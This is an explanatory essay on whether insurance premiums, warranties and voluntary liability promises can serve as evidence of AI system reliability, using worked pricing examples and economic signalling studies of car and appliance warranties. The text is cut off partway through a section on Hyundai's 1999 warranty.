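# Insurance, Warranties and Liability Promises as Evidence of AI Reliability

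## How insurance, warranties and liability promises put a price on failure

Insurance policies, warranties and promises to accept liability are agreements about who will pay if something goes wrong. Whoever agrees to pay does so before anyone knows the outcome, and can lose money if failures are more frequent or more costly than expected. These agreements may therefore be evidence of how reliable artificial intelligence (AI) is. Businesses are giving AI systems work such as driving cars, answering customers and writing software. Some insurers charge to cover the risk, others refuse to cover it, and some sellers offer to pay for failures themselves.

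People forecasting the effects of AI need to know how often these systems fail at real work and what the failures cost. The usual evidence is scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks that researchers use to evaluate systems before, or apart from, real use. A high score shows that a system can do those tasks under test conditions, but not how well it will handle customers who phrase things oddly or a database that stops responding. Benchmark scores also don't usually reflect the cost of errors, so a misspelt name and a $10,000 refund to the wrong person may each count as one failed task.

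### Capability and reliability

Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do. Reliability is how rarely it fails at its task in actual use. The two often increase together, but not always.

Customers of a hypothetical shop make easy requests, such as moving a delivery date, and hard ones, such as untangling a dispute over three half-returned orders. Agent A handles every easy request and fails every hard one. Agent B handles nine in ten of each kind, and nobody can predict which ones it will get wrong. On a benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, A scores 50% and B scores 90%, so B is more capable. But if 95% of the shop's real requests are easy, A fails 5% of the time and B fails 10%. The shop can also send the hard requests to its staff. A then makes no errors, while B still gets one in ten easy requests wrong. If five customers ask B for the same simple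 change, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all five right is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 for this kind of unpredictability. They ran each model five times on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. For a task on which a model succeeds a fraction *p* of the time, their consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². It equals 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A would score 1 and agent B 0.64. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction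 without changing its meaning. However, the newest models broke fewer rules than earlier ones, and their stated confidence matched their success rate better.

Overall, reliability on their measure rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. But that measure deliberately leaves out the average success rate, so a model could fail much less often and still gain little on it. Both tests are also benchmarks, and one is very small.

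There is some evidence that AI failures per use are falling. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance business that employs the lead author. An index of recorded AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The paper calls the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and the incident count includes deliberate misuse as well as malfunctions.

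### One policy from application to renewal

Suppose the shop chooses an agent that answers customers, moves deliveries and issues refunds without an employee approving each step. The shop then applies for insurance against the agent's mistakes. Both the shop and the figures that follow are invented.

The insurer begins with underwriting, which means deciding whether to cover the risk, on what terms and at what price. Following Trout and colleagues' suggestions, its underwriter asks whether the agent deals with customers or only with staff, how open-ended its work is, who at the shop is responsible for it, and whether it recommends actions or carries them out. The last question matters a good deal because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable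 when it works on its own.

The shop knows more about its agent than the insurer does, and the businesses with the worst agents have the most reason to buy cover, a tendency called adverse selection. So the underwriter wants evidence as well as the shop's answers. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for sorting applicants but less so for pricing cover for a particular agent. They recommend pricing it with tests that imitate the agent's work, along with red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave and see how bad the damage could get. The shop also has records from a trial of 200,000 conversations, in which the agent made ten mistakes big enough to lead to a claim. Those mistakes would have cost the insurer $4,000 each on average.

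The insurer must now set a price before it knows its costs. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for actuaries, contrast this with selling a can of soup, where the seller knows what the can cost to make. The insurer starts from expected loss, which is the probability of a claim multiplied by its average cost. Ten mistakes in 200,000 conversations is one in 20,000, so each conversation carries an expected loss of 20 cents. The shop's exposure, meaning the amount of activity that can produce a claim, is a million conversations in the coming year. The insurer can therefore expect 50 claims and a loss of $200,000.

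The premium, or price of the policy, has to be higher than the expected loss because the insurer adds a loading for its expenses, its profit, the capital it must hold and its uncertainty. The uncertainty here is large because ten mistakes are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if mistakes occur independently, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 24 to 92 claims per million conversations. The insurer settles on a loading of $200,000 and a premium of $400,000, but someone who saw only the premium could not tell that half of it was loading.

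The policy also limits what the insurer has to pay. The shop pays the first $1,000 of every loss, the deductible, which gives it a reason to keep watching the agent. If the insurer covered the whole loss, the shop might take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. The insurer will pay at most $5 million in the year, which is the policy's limit. The policy also has an exclusion, a clause that removes a named kind of loss from coverage. It excludes mistakes that originate in the agent's underlying language model, which the shop's supplier rents from another company. Thousands of businesses may depend on the same model, so one fault in it could bring claims from many of them at once. Such correlated losses are much harder for an insurer to absorb than separate losses spread over time. The insurer also buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to protect itself against a bad year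 across all its AI policies.

This policy is affirmative coverage because it names the agent's mistakes and promises payment for them. Silent coverage, where an older policy neither names nor excludes AI, is far more common. Nobody has priced the AI risk in these policies, so forecasters have no AI premium to use as evidence. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026.

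In the fourth month, the agent tells a customer that a sofa comes with a lifetime right of return, and the mistake costs the shop $6,000. The shop files a claim. The insurer's adjuster reads the logs, checks the shop's instructions to the agent, and may rerun the customer's messages on the language model alone. If the mistake comes from the model itself, the exclusion applies. Trout and colleagues warn that an insurer could hardly enforce such an exclusion without good records. Here the fault lies in the shop's own set-up, so the insurer pays $5,000, which is the loss minus the $1,000 deductible. The insurer also holds reserves for claims that have not yet been filed or settled.

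At renewal, the insurer calculates its loss ratio, which is the amount paid and reserved for claims divided by premiums earned. The 80 claims cost $320,000 against a premium of $400,000, so the ratio is 80%, compared with the 50% the insurer expected. The insurer can raise the premium, require changes to the AI agent, add exclusions or decline to renew.

The loss ratio jumped because the shop used the agent more. The agent handled 1.6 million conversations, not a million, and 80 claims in 1.6 million is one in 20,000, exactly the rate in the trial. A forecaster who saw only the loss ratio might wrongly conclude that the agent had got worse. Trout and colleagues recommend tying premiums to usage, which would remove this distortion, but the figures would still omit mistakes that cost less than the deductible.

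### Four acts that might carry information

The insurance premium is one of four ways a company might reveal what it believes about an AI system's failures. The four differ in who pays when the system fails and what that party can see.

For a set price, an insurer covers losses between the deductible and the limit, and passes part of the largest losses to reinsurers. It sees applications, test results and claims from many customers, which no single customer does. But it rarely learns how the developer trained the system or what the developer's private tests found.

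An insurer can also refuse coverage, either by turning an applicant away or by excluding AI from its policies, as a growing number now do. The loss then stays with the business that uses the system or with whoever was harmed. A refusal is harder to interpret than a price because it can have several causes. The insurer may have studied the agent and found it unreliable, it may not know how reliable the agent is, or it may consider the typical agent reliable and fear only that a shared model will fail everywhere at once.

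Sellers make promises of their own. A warranty is a seller's promise to repair, replace or pay if a product fails, and an indemnity is a contractual promise to bear another party's losses or legal costs, for instance if someone sues the shop over what its agent wrote. In both cases the seller pays. It is also the party most likely to know the product's faults, since it has its own tests, its customers' complaints and sometimes their usage records. What it sees less well is how carefully each customer will use the product. (The NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, published by the association of US state insurance regulators, gives "warranty" another sense: cover for repairs after the normal warranty has run out. Where an insurer sells such cover, it is the insurer's money at risk, and the purchase says little about the maker's confidence.)

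The fourth act is voluntary liability acceptance, a company's promise to pay for harm that the law would not clearly make it pay for. The maker of a delivery robot might announce that it will compensate anyone the robot injures, whether or not a court would find the maker at fault. The maker bears the loss, and it may hold records from every robot it has on the streets. The promise adds little evidence if courts would hold the maker liable anyway, because it then costs the maker little. Its value as evidence also depends on the operating conditions attached, meaning the roads, speeds, weather or tasks the maker permits. For example, a promise limited to dry pavements at walking pace is not evidence of how safely the robot operates on ice.

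### Three tests of a signal

Any of these acts could be good evidence or close to worthless, and three questions help to tell which.

*Does the party know something that the public does not?* The shop's insurer does, because it has seen the trial records. If an insurer worked only from published benchmark scores, a forecaster could learn nothing from its price that was not already in those scores. Underwriters may not be well informed, either. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different groups and questions, so the gap between their results does not measure anyone's error, but it is still a reason for concern.

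Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have a financial stake in being right, unlike firms that only test or certify AI systems. Several of them work in insurance and so have an interest in the argument, but the basic point seems right. The size of the stake still needs checking. If a software company charges $10,000 a year for an agent, promises a refund if the agent fails badly, and one customer in twenty claims, the promise costs an average of $500 per customer. The company could recover that with a slightly higher fee, so it could make the same offer for a mediocre product and treat the refunds as advertising. A promise to cover customers' losses in full could cost the company far more. An insurer's stake also shrinks if the policy limit is low or reinsurers carry most of the risk.

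*Does it act before other evidence is public?* A seller who announces a warranty on a product's launch day does so before customers have any experience to report, while an insurer that cuts a premium after two years of published accident figures acts after the evidence is public. Claims data also builds up slowly. Werner and Modlin note that the claims on an insurer's books may not match the final cost of a group of policies for many years. Trout and colleagues expect that useful claims data on AI could take a year or more to reach underwriters, by which time much of it would describe systems that businesses had already changed. Late figures can still show the cost of failures that a benchmark only counts, but they give forecasters no advance warning.

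## What a premium or a guarantee can reveal in theory

An insurer bases its premium on its estimate of future losses, so a forecaster who sees the premium can try to infer the estimate. Similarly, a forecaster can try to infer from a guarantee what the seller must believe about its product. Both inferences can work only under conditions that real policies and guarantees often fail to meet.

### From a premium to a probability

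In a presentation on setting insurance rates, the Casualty Actuarial Society (2018), a professional body for actuaries, gives the usual way to build a price. The actuary adds up the expected losses, the cost of handling claims and the fixed expenses for each unit of exposure. The actuary then divides the total by one minus the shares of the premium that will go to profit and to variable expenses, such as sales commission. A simpler version leaves out the fixed expenses and adds a risk load, which is the part of the loading that pays for capital and uncertainty:

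*premium = (expected loss + risk load) / (1 − expense and profit share)*

Since expected loss is probability times average cost, anyone who knows the other terms can solve for the probability of a claim:

*claim probability = (premium × (1 − expense and profit share) − risk load) / average cost of a claim*

Suppose a business pays $1,200 for a year's cover, 35% of that goes to expenses and profit, and each claim costs the insurer $100,000. The insurer has $780 left to pay claims. With no risk load, that amount equals expected claims if the probability of a claim is 0.78%, or about one claim a year for every 128 such policies.

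The insurer's estimate is usually no higher than that figure, because any risk load comes out of the same $780. If the load is $400, the expected loss is $380 and the insurer's estimate is 0.38%. But an insurer may charge less than its formula indicates. Werner and Modlin's textbook has a chapter on the regulations, operational constraints and market conditions that affect the final price. An insurer that wants to win customers in a new market might knowingly accept losses for a few years, and its estimate could then be above 0.78%.

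Outsiders also have to guess the other inputs. If expenses and profit take 50% of the premium instead of 35%, the break-even probability falls only slightly, to 0.60%. If they take 35% but the average claim costs $25,000 instead of $100,000, it rises to 3.12%.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

Even with the right inputs, the result is the probability that the insurer pays, and many failures lead to no payment. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a method for insuring AI agents that makes the difference between failure and payment explicit. The insurer pays the part of a covered loss above the deductible, up to the limit. If the loss has size *S*, the deductible is *D* and the limit is *C*, the payment is min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*), before any share that the customer agrees to bear.

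If the $1,200 policy had a deductible of $10,000, the system could make a $9,000 mistake every month and the insurer would owe nothing. The insurer would expect to pay the same claims as for a system that made no small mistakes, so it could charge the same premium.

A premium doesn't reflect how far losses exceed the policy limit. With a limit of $100,000, the insurer pays the same for a loss of $120,000 as for one of $5 million. A forecaster who knows that a typical failure costs $500,000, and divides the $780 by that amount, gets a failure probability of 0.16%, about a fifth of the correct 0.78%. Exclusions can also make a system look more reliable than it is. If half of all serious failures start in the underlying language model and the policy excludes them, a claim probability of 0.78% corresponds to a failure probability of 1.56%.

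A large risk load, by contrast, makes the system look worse than it is. Xu and colleagues set the load as a multiple of the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. For a business with a 0.78% chance of losing $100,000, the expected loss is $780, but the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes is $15,600. With a multiple of 0.3, one of the values they test, the load is $4,680 and the price before expenses is $5,460. An outsider who ignored the load would infer a claim probability of 5.46%, seven times the true one.

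An insurer with many policies would need a much smaller load on each, as long as the losses were independent. Suppose it sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim. The expected cost is $1,000 per policy, and if the claims are independent, the standard deviation of the average cost per policy is about $100. Now suppose that all 10,000 customers use the same model, and that there is a 1% chance of a bad update that makes every one of them claim. The expected cost is still $1,000 per policy, but the standard deviation is almost $10,000, and Xu and colleagues show that selling more policies would not reduce it. Each customer's system is equally reliable in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second and has good reason to charge more.

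Insurers cannot realistically leave out the load. In a simulated portfolio, Xu and colleagues found that their heaviest load raised the rate at which premiums covered claims and administration from 4.5% to 79.8%. Fewer customers bought cover at the higher price.

### Why insurers charge more for a vague probability

An insurer may also charge more simply because it does not know how likely a loss is. Economists call this ambiguity. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, measured its effect by asking actuaries in North America to price a one-year warranty for an imaginary computer maker. One component might break during the year, and each repair would cost $100. Some of the 469 actuaries who replied were told that experts had tested the component and agreed on the probability of a breakdown (0.1%, 1% or 10%). Others were given the same probability as a "best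 estimate", but were told that the experts disagreed and not to be confident in the figure. All were asked to leave out expenses, so any amount above the expected loss was a risk load.

When computers broke down independently, expected loss averaged 85% of the actuaries' price if the probability of a breakdown was known and 56% if it was vague, equivalent to prices of about $1.18 and $1.79 per dollar of expected loss. When a fault in one computer meant a fault in all of them, the ratios fell to 60% and 36%, or about $1.67 and $2.78 per dollar. Six actuaries refused to insure the computers. All six had a vague probability, and five also faced the risk that every unit would fail together.

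Some of this caution is justified. Suppose one expert puts the chance of failure at 10%, another puts it at 30%, and the insurer trusts them equally. For a single policy, that is the same as a known probability of 20%. But with 10,000 independent policies and a known probability of 20%, the insurer can expect 2,000 claims, give or take about 80. If instead one of the two experts is right, it will get either about 1,000 claims or about 3,000, so it needs enough capital for 3,000.

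The actuaries went further than this reasoning supports. If all the computers work or all of them fail, the insurer is effectively making a single bet, and the standard economic theory of choice under risk predicts the same price whether the probability is known or vague. The actuaries still charged more when it was vague. Seventy of them left notes explaining their reasoning, and 30 of those calculated the expected loss and then simply named a higher price. One actuary priced a 35% chance of losing $100,000 at $35,000 when the probability was known. When it was vague, the same actuary multiplied that price by 1.25 to get $43,750 and wrote "conf factor" beside the calculation.

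Hogarth and Kunreuther suggest that actuaries price cautiously partly because they have to justify their prices to underwriters, and a cautious price is easier to defend. They suggest that insurers also worry about the winner's curse. The company with the lowest price gets the business, and it is often the one that underestimated the risk, so each company adds a margin that grows with the uncertainty.

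The actuaries also added proportionally more to the price for rare failures than for common ones. On average, expected loss was 72% of the price when the probability of failure was 10%, but only 49% when it was 0.1%. If prices followed those averages, a hundredfold fall in the failure rate would reduce the price only about 68-fold. A forecaster who assumed that premiums fall in proportion to failures would underestimate how much the product had improved.

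The actuaries were answering a questionnaire, so they didn't risk losing customers to a cheaper rival. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) found that underwriters and reinsurers also dislike ambiguity when they set premiums. An insurer that passes part of a poorly understood risk to a reinsurer may therefore pay a second ambiguity load, which it has to recover from its own customers.

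The average prices in a later experiment, often cited for the same conclusion, are weaker evidence than they look. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 people at US insurance companies to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires, with a loss of $100,000 per home. In one version, two modelling firms agreed that the annual probability was 1%. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. In a third, one firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%. Average one-year premiums were 25% higher for the range and 30% higher for the conflicting estimates than for the agreed 1%.

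An insurer with no dislike of ambiguity would also have charged 25% more if it had simply used the midpoint of 0.5% and 2%, which is 1.25%, instead of 1%. Cabantous and colleagues chose 1% because it is the geometric mean of the two figures. They also checked their result against the ordinary average, but they used an expected loss of $1,125, whereas 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250. The median premiums are more persuasive because they rose by between 50% and 92.5%. The actuaries' survey is still the cleaner test because it gave both groups the same best estimate.

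A high premium can therefore mean that a system fails often or that the insurer has little idea how often it fails. A premium can also fall without any change in the product. For example, an insurer that had collected enough data might lower its price from $1.79 to $1.18 per dollar of expected loss, a drop of about a third. To interpret a fall in the premium for an AI system, one needs to know whether the insurer had recently gained many claims records.

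### When only a reliable seller can afford the promise

Guarantees avoid one of these problems because the seller often knows its own failure rate, but it still has to convince buyers. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a lawyer who could describe every past case and explain why each defeat was someone else's fault, though a client would struggle to check any of it. A fee of $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss is much simpler, and both sides can see who won. A warranty works the same way, since a breakdown is easier to verify than the quality of a design.

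Suppose two sellers have products that look identical, and each considers offering a guarantee that pays $1,000 if the product fails. The reliable seller's product fails 2% of the time, so the guarantee would cost it $20 a unit on average. The weak seller's product fails 8% of the time, so the guarantee would cost it $80. If buyers will pay $50 more for a product with the guarantee, the reliable seller would gain $30 a unit by offering it and the weak seller would lose $30. Only the reliable seller offers it, so buyers can tell the two apart.

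In general, the guarantee separates the sellers if its benefit to them lies between the two costs:

*reliable seller's failure rate × payout < benefit of offering < weak seller's failure rate × payout*

Economists call this a separating condition. The benefit includes any extra sales or publicity as well as a higher price. If offering the guarantee is worth $100 a unit in marketing, both sellers gain by offering it, and buyers can no longer use the offer to identify the better seller.

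The condition also assumes that the weak seller will pay what it owes. Suppose it will be insolvent in 60% of the cases in which it should pay. Its expected cost then falls from $80 to $32, less than the $50 benefit, so it makes the same offer as the reliable seller. In this example, any insolvency rate above 37.5% has the same effect.

Customers who never claim have a similar effect. Earlier models had assumed that all buyers would seek redress, and Golding (1982), in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, examined the case where some do not. If only half the buyers in the example claim, the guarantee costs the sellers $10 and $40, and again both can profit from offering it.

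| Terms of the guarantee | Reliable seller's gain per unit | Weak seller's gain per unit | Who offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 payout, $50 benefit | $30 | −$30 | Reliable seller only |
| $1,000 payout, $100 benefit | $80 | $20 | Both |
| $2,000 payout, $100 benefit | $60 | −$60 | Reliable seller only |
| $1,000 payout, $50 benefit, weak seller insolvent in 60% of cases | $30 | $18 | Both |
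| $1,000 payout, $50 benefit, half of buyers claim | $40 | $10 | Both |

The third row shows that the size of the payout relative to the benefit matters more than the wording of the guarantee. Doubling the payout restores the separation if the marketing value stays at $100.

Insolvency does the most damage when losses are correlated. A small company can easily refund one customer in fifty over a year. If one fault affects every customer in the same week, the company may have no money left to pay them, even if it made the promise sincerely. An insurer's backing could solve this problem. It could also make guarantees separate reliable sellers from weak ones again, but only if the insurer can tell them apart and charges the weak ones more. Grossman thought insurers rarely charged different prices to cover different sellers' products. When the price is the same for every seller, an insured guarantee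 shows that customers are likely to get their money, but it is very little evidence of how often the product fails.

### Two theories of the same signal

Michael Spence published the best-known model of warranties as signals in 1977. As Grossman describes it, many sellers compete, their costs depend on their quality, and the better firms offer larger warranties. Buyers have to know the statistical relationship between warranties and quality before they can learn anything from an offer. A forecaster is in the same position, and for a new kind of product there may be no such record to consult. (Researchers have since tested whether the relationship holds for cars, appliances and other goods.)

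In Grossman's own model, a single seller knows the quality of its product and will never deal with its customers again. A full warranty leaves the buyer equally well off whether the product works or fails. If the product is worth $1,000 when it works and nothing when it fails, a full warranty pays $1,000 on failure, so the buyer will pay up to $1,000 whatever the failure rate. At that price, the seller keeps an average of $980 if its product fails 2% of the time and $920 if it fails 8% of the time.

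Suppose the seller instead offers the product for $950 with no warranty. A reliable seller would never do this, since it could make $980 with the warranty. A weak seller would, because $950 is more than $920. The buyer therefore concludes that the product is the weak one, worth at most $920, and refuses to buy. The weak seller then has to offer the full warranty as well.

The same logic applies to anything a seller could prove but chooses not to. Grossman imagines a seller who truthfully says that a box contains at least six apples. Buyers should assume that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

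Under Spence's assumptions, a generous warranty is evidence of a better seller. Under Grossman's, every seller offers a full warranty, so the offer does not distinguish between them, and a partial warranty would indicate a weak seller. Differences in quality would still show up in how much each seller later paid in claims. A company's warranty costs, if it publishes them, may therefore be more useful to a forecaster than its warranty terms.

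Few markets look like Grossman's model, as he recognised. He was surprised that warranties were not more common, and observed that people can buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sells them a burglar alarm. His result assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of failure. A seller with complete confidence in its product may still not offer a full guarantee because it fears that customers will be careless.

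### Warranties as a division of responsibility

George Priest proposed a rival theory in 1981, centred on the customer's behaviour. As *A theory of the consumer product warranty* (1982) summarises it, a warranty divides two jobs between the maker and the customer: making the product last, and insuring against the losses when it fails. Each job goes to whichever side can do it more cheaply, and this alone determines the terms. The theory assumes that consumers already know how likely a defect is, so the warranty cannot act as a signal of reliability.

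A washing machine maker can prevent motor faults by using better parts, and it can spread the cost of the remaining repairs over thousands of customers. The owner can prevent damage from overloading far more easily than the maker can. Priest's theory therefore predicts a warranty that covers the motor and excludes overloading. The exclusion reflects the owner's control over the load, so it does not imply that the maker expects its machines to break under heavy loads.

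The two theories can explain the same event differently. Suppose a maker extends its warranty from one year to three. If the warranty is a signal, the maker is probably confident that the product will last. On Priest's account, the maker may instead have found a cheaper way to repair it. A company that once paid $100 to send a technician, and can now fix the fault remotely for $10, could cover many more failures for the same money.

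More than one theory can explain the same guarantee. Its exclusions may follow Priest's logic, and it may still be expensive enough to deter a weak seller. Comparing companies with similar repair costs and similar customers can help separate the explanations. If one company offers much broader cover than the others, the reason is less likely to be cheap repairs and more likely to be confidence in the product.

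### How buyers of cover change the evidence

So far we have treated the failure rate as a fixed property of the product. But the rate an insurer sees also depends on who buys cover (adverse selection) and how they behave once they have it (moral hazard).

Suppose half of the businesses using a system each have a 0.4% chance of a $100,000 claim each year, and the other half each have a 1.2% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges each business $800 a year, ignoring expenses. The safer businesses expect to lose only $400 a year and will pay at most $600 for protection, so they drop out. The insurer then has to raise the premium to $1,200 to cover claims from the rest. The premium rises by half even though no business's system has become less reliable.

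Xu and colleagues simulated this process for AI agents. When the insurer charged every customer of a product the same premium, businesses with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 for each task insured, while some that used agents for financial operations received a subsidy of up to $55,000. The low-risk customers left, and the premium rose towards the cost of covering the riskiest ones. The amounts depend on loss scenarios the researchers built from public incidents, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

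An outsider who infers a failure rate from the average premium will therefore tend to overestimate the rate for users as a whole. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that insurers can respond by offering full cover at a high price alongside a cheaper policy that covers less of the loss. Businesses that expect many claims choose full cover, and those that expect few choose the partial policy. If an insurer publishes such a menu, its customers' choices are evidence too. A business that knowingly takes a large deductible to save on its premium probably expects few claims, unless it is short of cash.

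Moral hazard changes the rate of losses. Suppose a shop's employees review every large refund that its AI agent proposes and catch half of the mistakes. Once the shop has insurance, it stops the reviews. Its claims double, although the agent makes as many mistakes as before. Claims from insured businesses can therefore make a system look less reliable than it would be with a careful user.

Insurers try to prevent this with deductibles and with conditions on how customers use the product, but those conditions can make the product look more reliable than it would be without them. Using records of 1,000 coding tasks performed by AI agents, Xu and colleagues estimated that selective checks before risky actions would reduce the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, while better pricing alone would leave it unchanged. If an insurer requires such checks and then lowers its premium, the lower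 price reflects both the agent and its supervision, so it would be a poor guide to how the agent performs unsupervised.

A guarantee can also change the seller's behaviour. A company that has to pay for failures has a reason to fix faults, monitor its product and turn away unsuitable customers. A guarantee may therefore make a product more reliable, even if the seller had no special confidence in it when it made the offer. The incentive weakens if the seller passes the cost of failures to an insurer whose premium does not depend on the seller's own claims.

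## Studies of whether longer warranties mean more reliable products

If warranties work as Spence described, makers of more reliable products should offer longer ones. In Priest's account they need not, because the terms depend on who can prevent or repair a fault more cheaply. Since about 1980, researchers have tested these predictions mainly on cars and household appliances, for which American buyers can look up both the warranty and independent ratings. The results conflict, and a recent study of cars suggests why.

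### Appliances and cars

*Are Warranties Accurate Signals of Product Reliability?* (Wiener, 1985) compared the warranties on several classes of consumer goods with reliability ratings from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that surveys owners. Products with better warranties tended to have better ratings. In 1988, Craig Kelley also found a link between warranties and reliability, using warranties from before and after the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975, a federal law that made sellers state their terms more clearly.

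Keith Bryant and Jennifer Gerner looked for the same link twice and did not find it, and Priest also failed to find it when he proposed his own theory. David Garvin reported in 1983 that, for some types of product, longer warranties went with lower reliability.

Even where longer warranties go with more reliable products, a warranty's length may be of little use to someone who already knows who made the product. Chu and Chintagunta (2011), in *An empirical test of warranty theories*, studied cars sold in the United States. As Lázár (2014) describes their method in *Quantifying the Economic Value of Warranties*, they tested whether the length of the powertrain warranty, which covers the engine and transmission, predicted a car's quality score after allowing for its price and main features. It did, but not once they compared cars from the same manufacturer. The result was the same when they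 used *Consumer Reports*' predictions of reliability.

Chu and Chintagunta concluded that car warranties do not signal quality once buyers know the brand. But Audi, BMW and Mercedes-Benz, which had 41 models in the sample, each used a single warranty length for all their models, so comparing those models cannot show whether a company gives longer cover to its more reliable cars. The result therefore provides little evidence about a company that deliberately guarantees one product for longer than another.

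*Warranty Length, Product Reliability, and Secondary Markets* (Fu, Atasu and Tereyagoglu, 2022) found that the most and least reliable makers in the US car industry tended to offer longer warranties than those in the middle. The data covered 2008 to 2013, and the reliability scores came from J.D. Power, a company that surveys car owners, according to *Warranty and reliability*, a summary by one author's school, the Darla Moore School of Business. In the summary's examples from 2008, Suzuki covered its powertrains for seven years, while Nissan, which had better reliability scores, covered them for five. Toyota also offered five years, and its more reliable luxury brand, Lexus, offered six.

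A U-shape could explain why earlier studies disagreed. A researcher who compared only Toyota and Lexus would conclude that longer warranties go with better cars, but one who compared only Suzuki and Nissan would conclude the opposite. In a sample of all four, the two patterns might cancel out.

Fu and colleagues think used cars explain the left side of the U. A long warranty is expensive for the maker of an unreliable car, and it makes used cars more attractive to people who might otherwise buy new. The maker can reduce both problems by buying back its old cars before they fail. A very reliable maker doesn't need to, since few of its cars break down. The data fit this explanation, but the researchers call that part of their work exploratory.

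*Warranty Signalling and Reputation* offers another explanation, based on reputation. In its model, a new product competes with an established one. Buyers already know how reliable the established product is, so its maker gains little by proving it. The newcomer has to persuade them, and may offer the longer warranty even though its product is less reliable. A forecaster who compares an AI start-up's guarantee with a long-established software company's standard terms could therefore wrongly conclude that the start-up's product is more reliable.

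### Claims costs and missing claims

As in Grossman's model, a company's claims payments can show differences that its warranty terms do not. Warranty Week (2004), a trade newsletter, reported that American carmakers' claims cost more than twice as much per vehicle as those of their top Japanese competitors. It projected 2003 costs of about $537 per vehicle at General Motors and $541 at Ford. Ford's powertrain warranty at the time lasted only three years or 36,000 miles, so generous cover does not explain its high costs.

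Claims costs also depend on the price of parts and labour, and on whether customers claim. Wang, Ye and colleagues, who study statistical methods for warranty data, point out that many owners of cheaper products never report a failure. If 100 of every 1,000 headphones break and only 40 of their owners claim, the maker will record a failure rate of 4% when the true rate is 10%.

### When buyers believe a warranty

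A seller gains from a warranty only if buyers value it, and some value it as evidence of quality. In *A Consumer-Side Experimental Examination of Signaling Theory*, Boulding and Kirmani (1993) set out when a better warranty should raise, lower or not affect people's opinion of a product, and tested consumers' reactions. In *No Pain, No Gain*, a review of how companies signal quality, Kirmani and Rao (2000) write that the experiment suggests warranties work as signals only for companies with good reputations.

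In two studies by Purohit and Srivastava, people ignored the warranty when a manufacturer with a poor reputation sold directly to them or through a retailer with a poor reputation. They took the warranty into account when the same manufacturer sold through a well-regarded retailer, apparently because the retailer's reputation made the promise more believable.

Data on actual purchases also suggest that buyers treat warranties as information about quality. *Consumers' perception of a warranty as a signal of quality* (Choi, 2006) analysed a US government survey from 1998 to 2002 that included 1,173 new-car buyers. A longer warranty made them more likely to choose a car. In a later version of this work with Ishii, which Lázár reviews, the warranty mattered more for cars that *Consumer Reports* had not rated and less to people who had already owned a car of the same brand. The study found no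 sign that the most cautious buyers valued the warranty most, as they should have if buyers wanted only insurance against repairs.

However, these results only show what buyers believed, and a warranty that attracts buyers can pay off even for the maker of a poor product. Guajardo Andrades (2012), in *Services in Manufacturing Industries*, estimated from US car sales between 2001 and 2007 that the typical buyer would pay about $850 for an extra year of warranty. By comparison, Warranty Week put the cost of all claims in 2003 at just under $476 per vehicle sold. Repairs become more common as cars age, so adding a year to the end of a warranty costs the maker more than covering an earlier year. Even so, a maker with well above average repair costs might profit from adding a year.

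Guajardo Andrades also found that a longer warranty increased demand more for lower-quality cars. This weakens the separating condition, which rests on the assumption that both sellers gain equally from a guarantee. In the earlier example, the guarantee cost the reliable seller $20 a unit and the weak seller $80. If the reliable seller gains only $10 a unit because buyers already trust it, and the weak seller gains $100, only the weak seller offers the guarantee. Buyers who took the guarantee as a sign of quality would then choose the less reliable product.

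### Hyundai's ten-year warranty

Hyundai had a poor reputation in the United States in the 1990s, and its long warranty is often cited as a success. On 23 September 1998, the company announced that it would cover the engine and transmission of its 1999 models for ten years or 100,000 miles, whichever came first. Most other parts would have "bumper-to-bumper" cover for five years or 60,000 miles. Its American chief executive said the terms showed "unshakable confidence" in every vehicle. The announcement, which The Auto Channel carried as *'Hyundai Advantage' Warranty Sets Standard* (1998), compared the terms with those of other carmakers.

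| Carmaker | Bumper-to-bumper cover | Powertrain cover |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai, 1994–1998 | 3 years / 36,000 miles | 5 years / 60,000 miles |
| Hyundai, 1999 models | 5 years / 60,000 miles | 10 years / 100,000 miles |
| Volkswagen, 1998 | 2 years / 24,000 miles | 10 years / 100,000 miles |
| Lexus, 1998 | 4 years / 50,000 miles | 6 years / 70,000 miles |
| Cadillac, 1998 | 4 years / 50,000 miles | 4 years / 50,000 miles |

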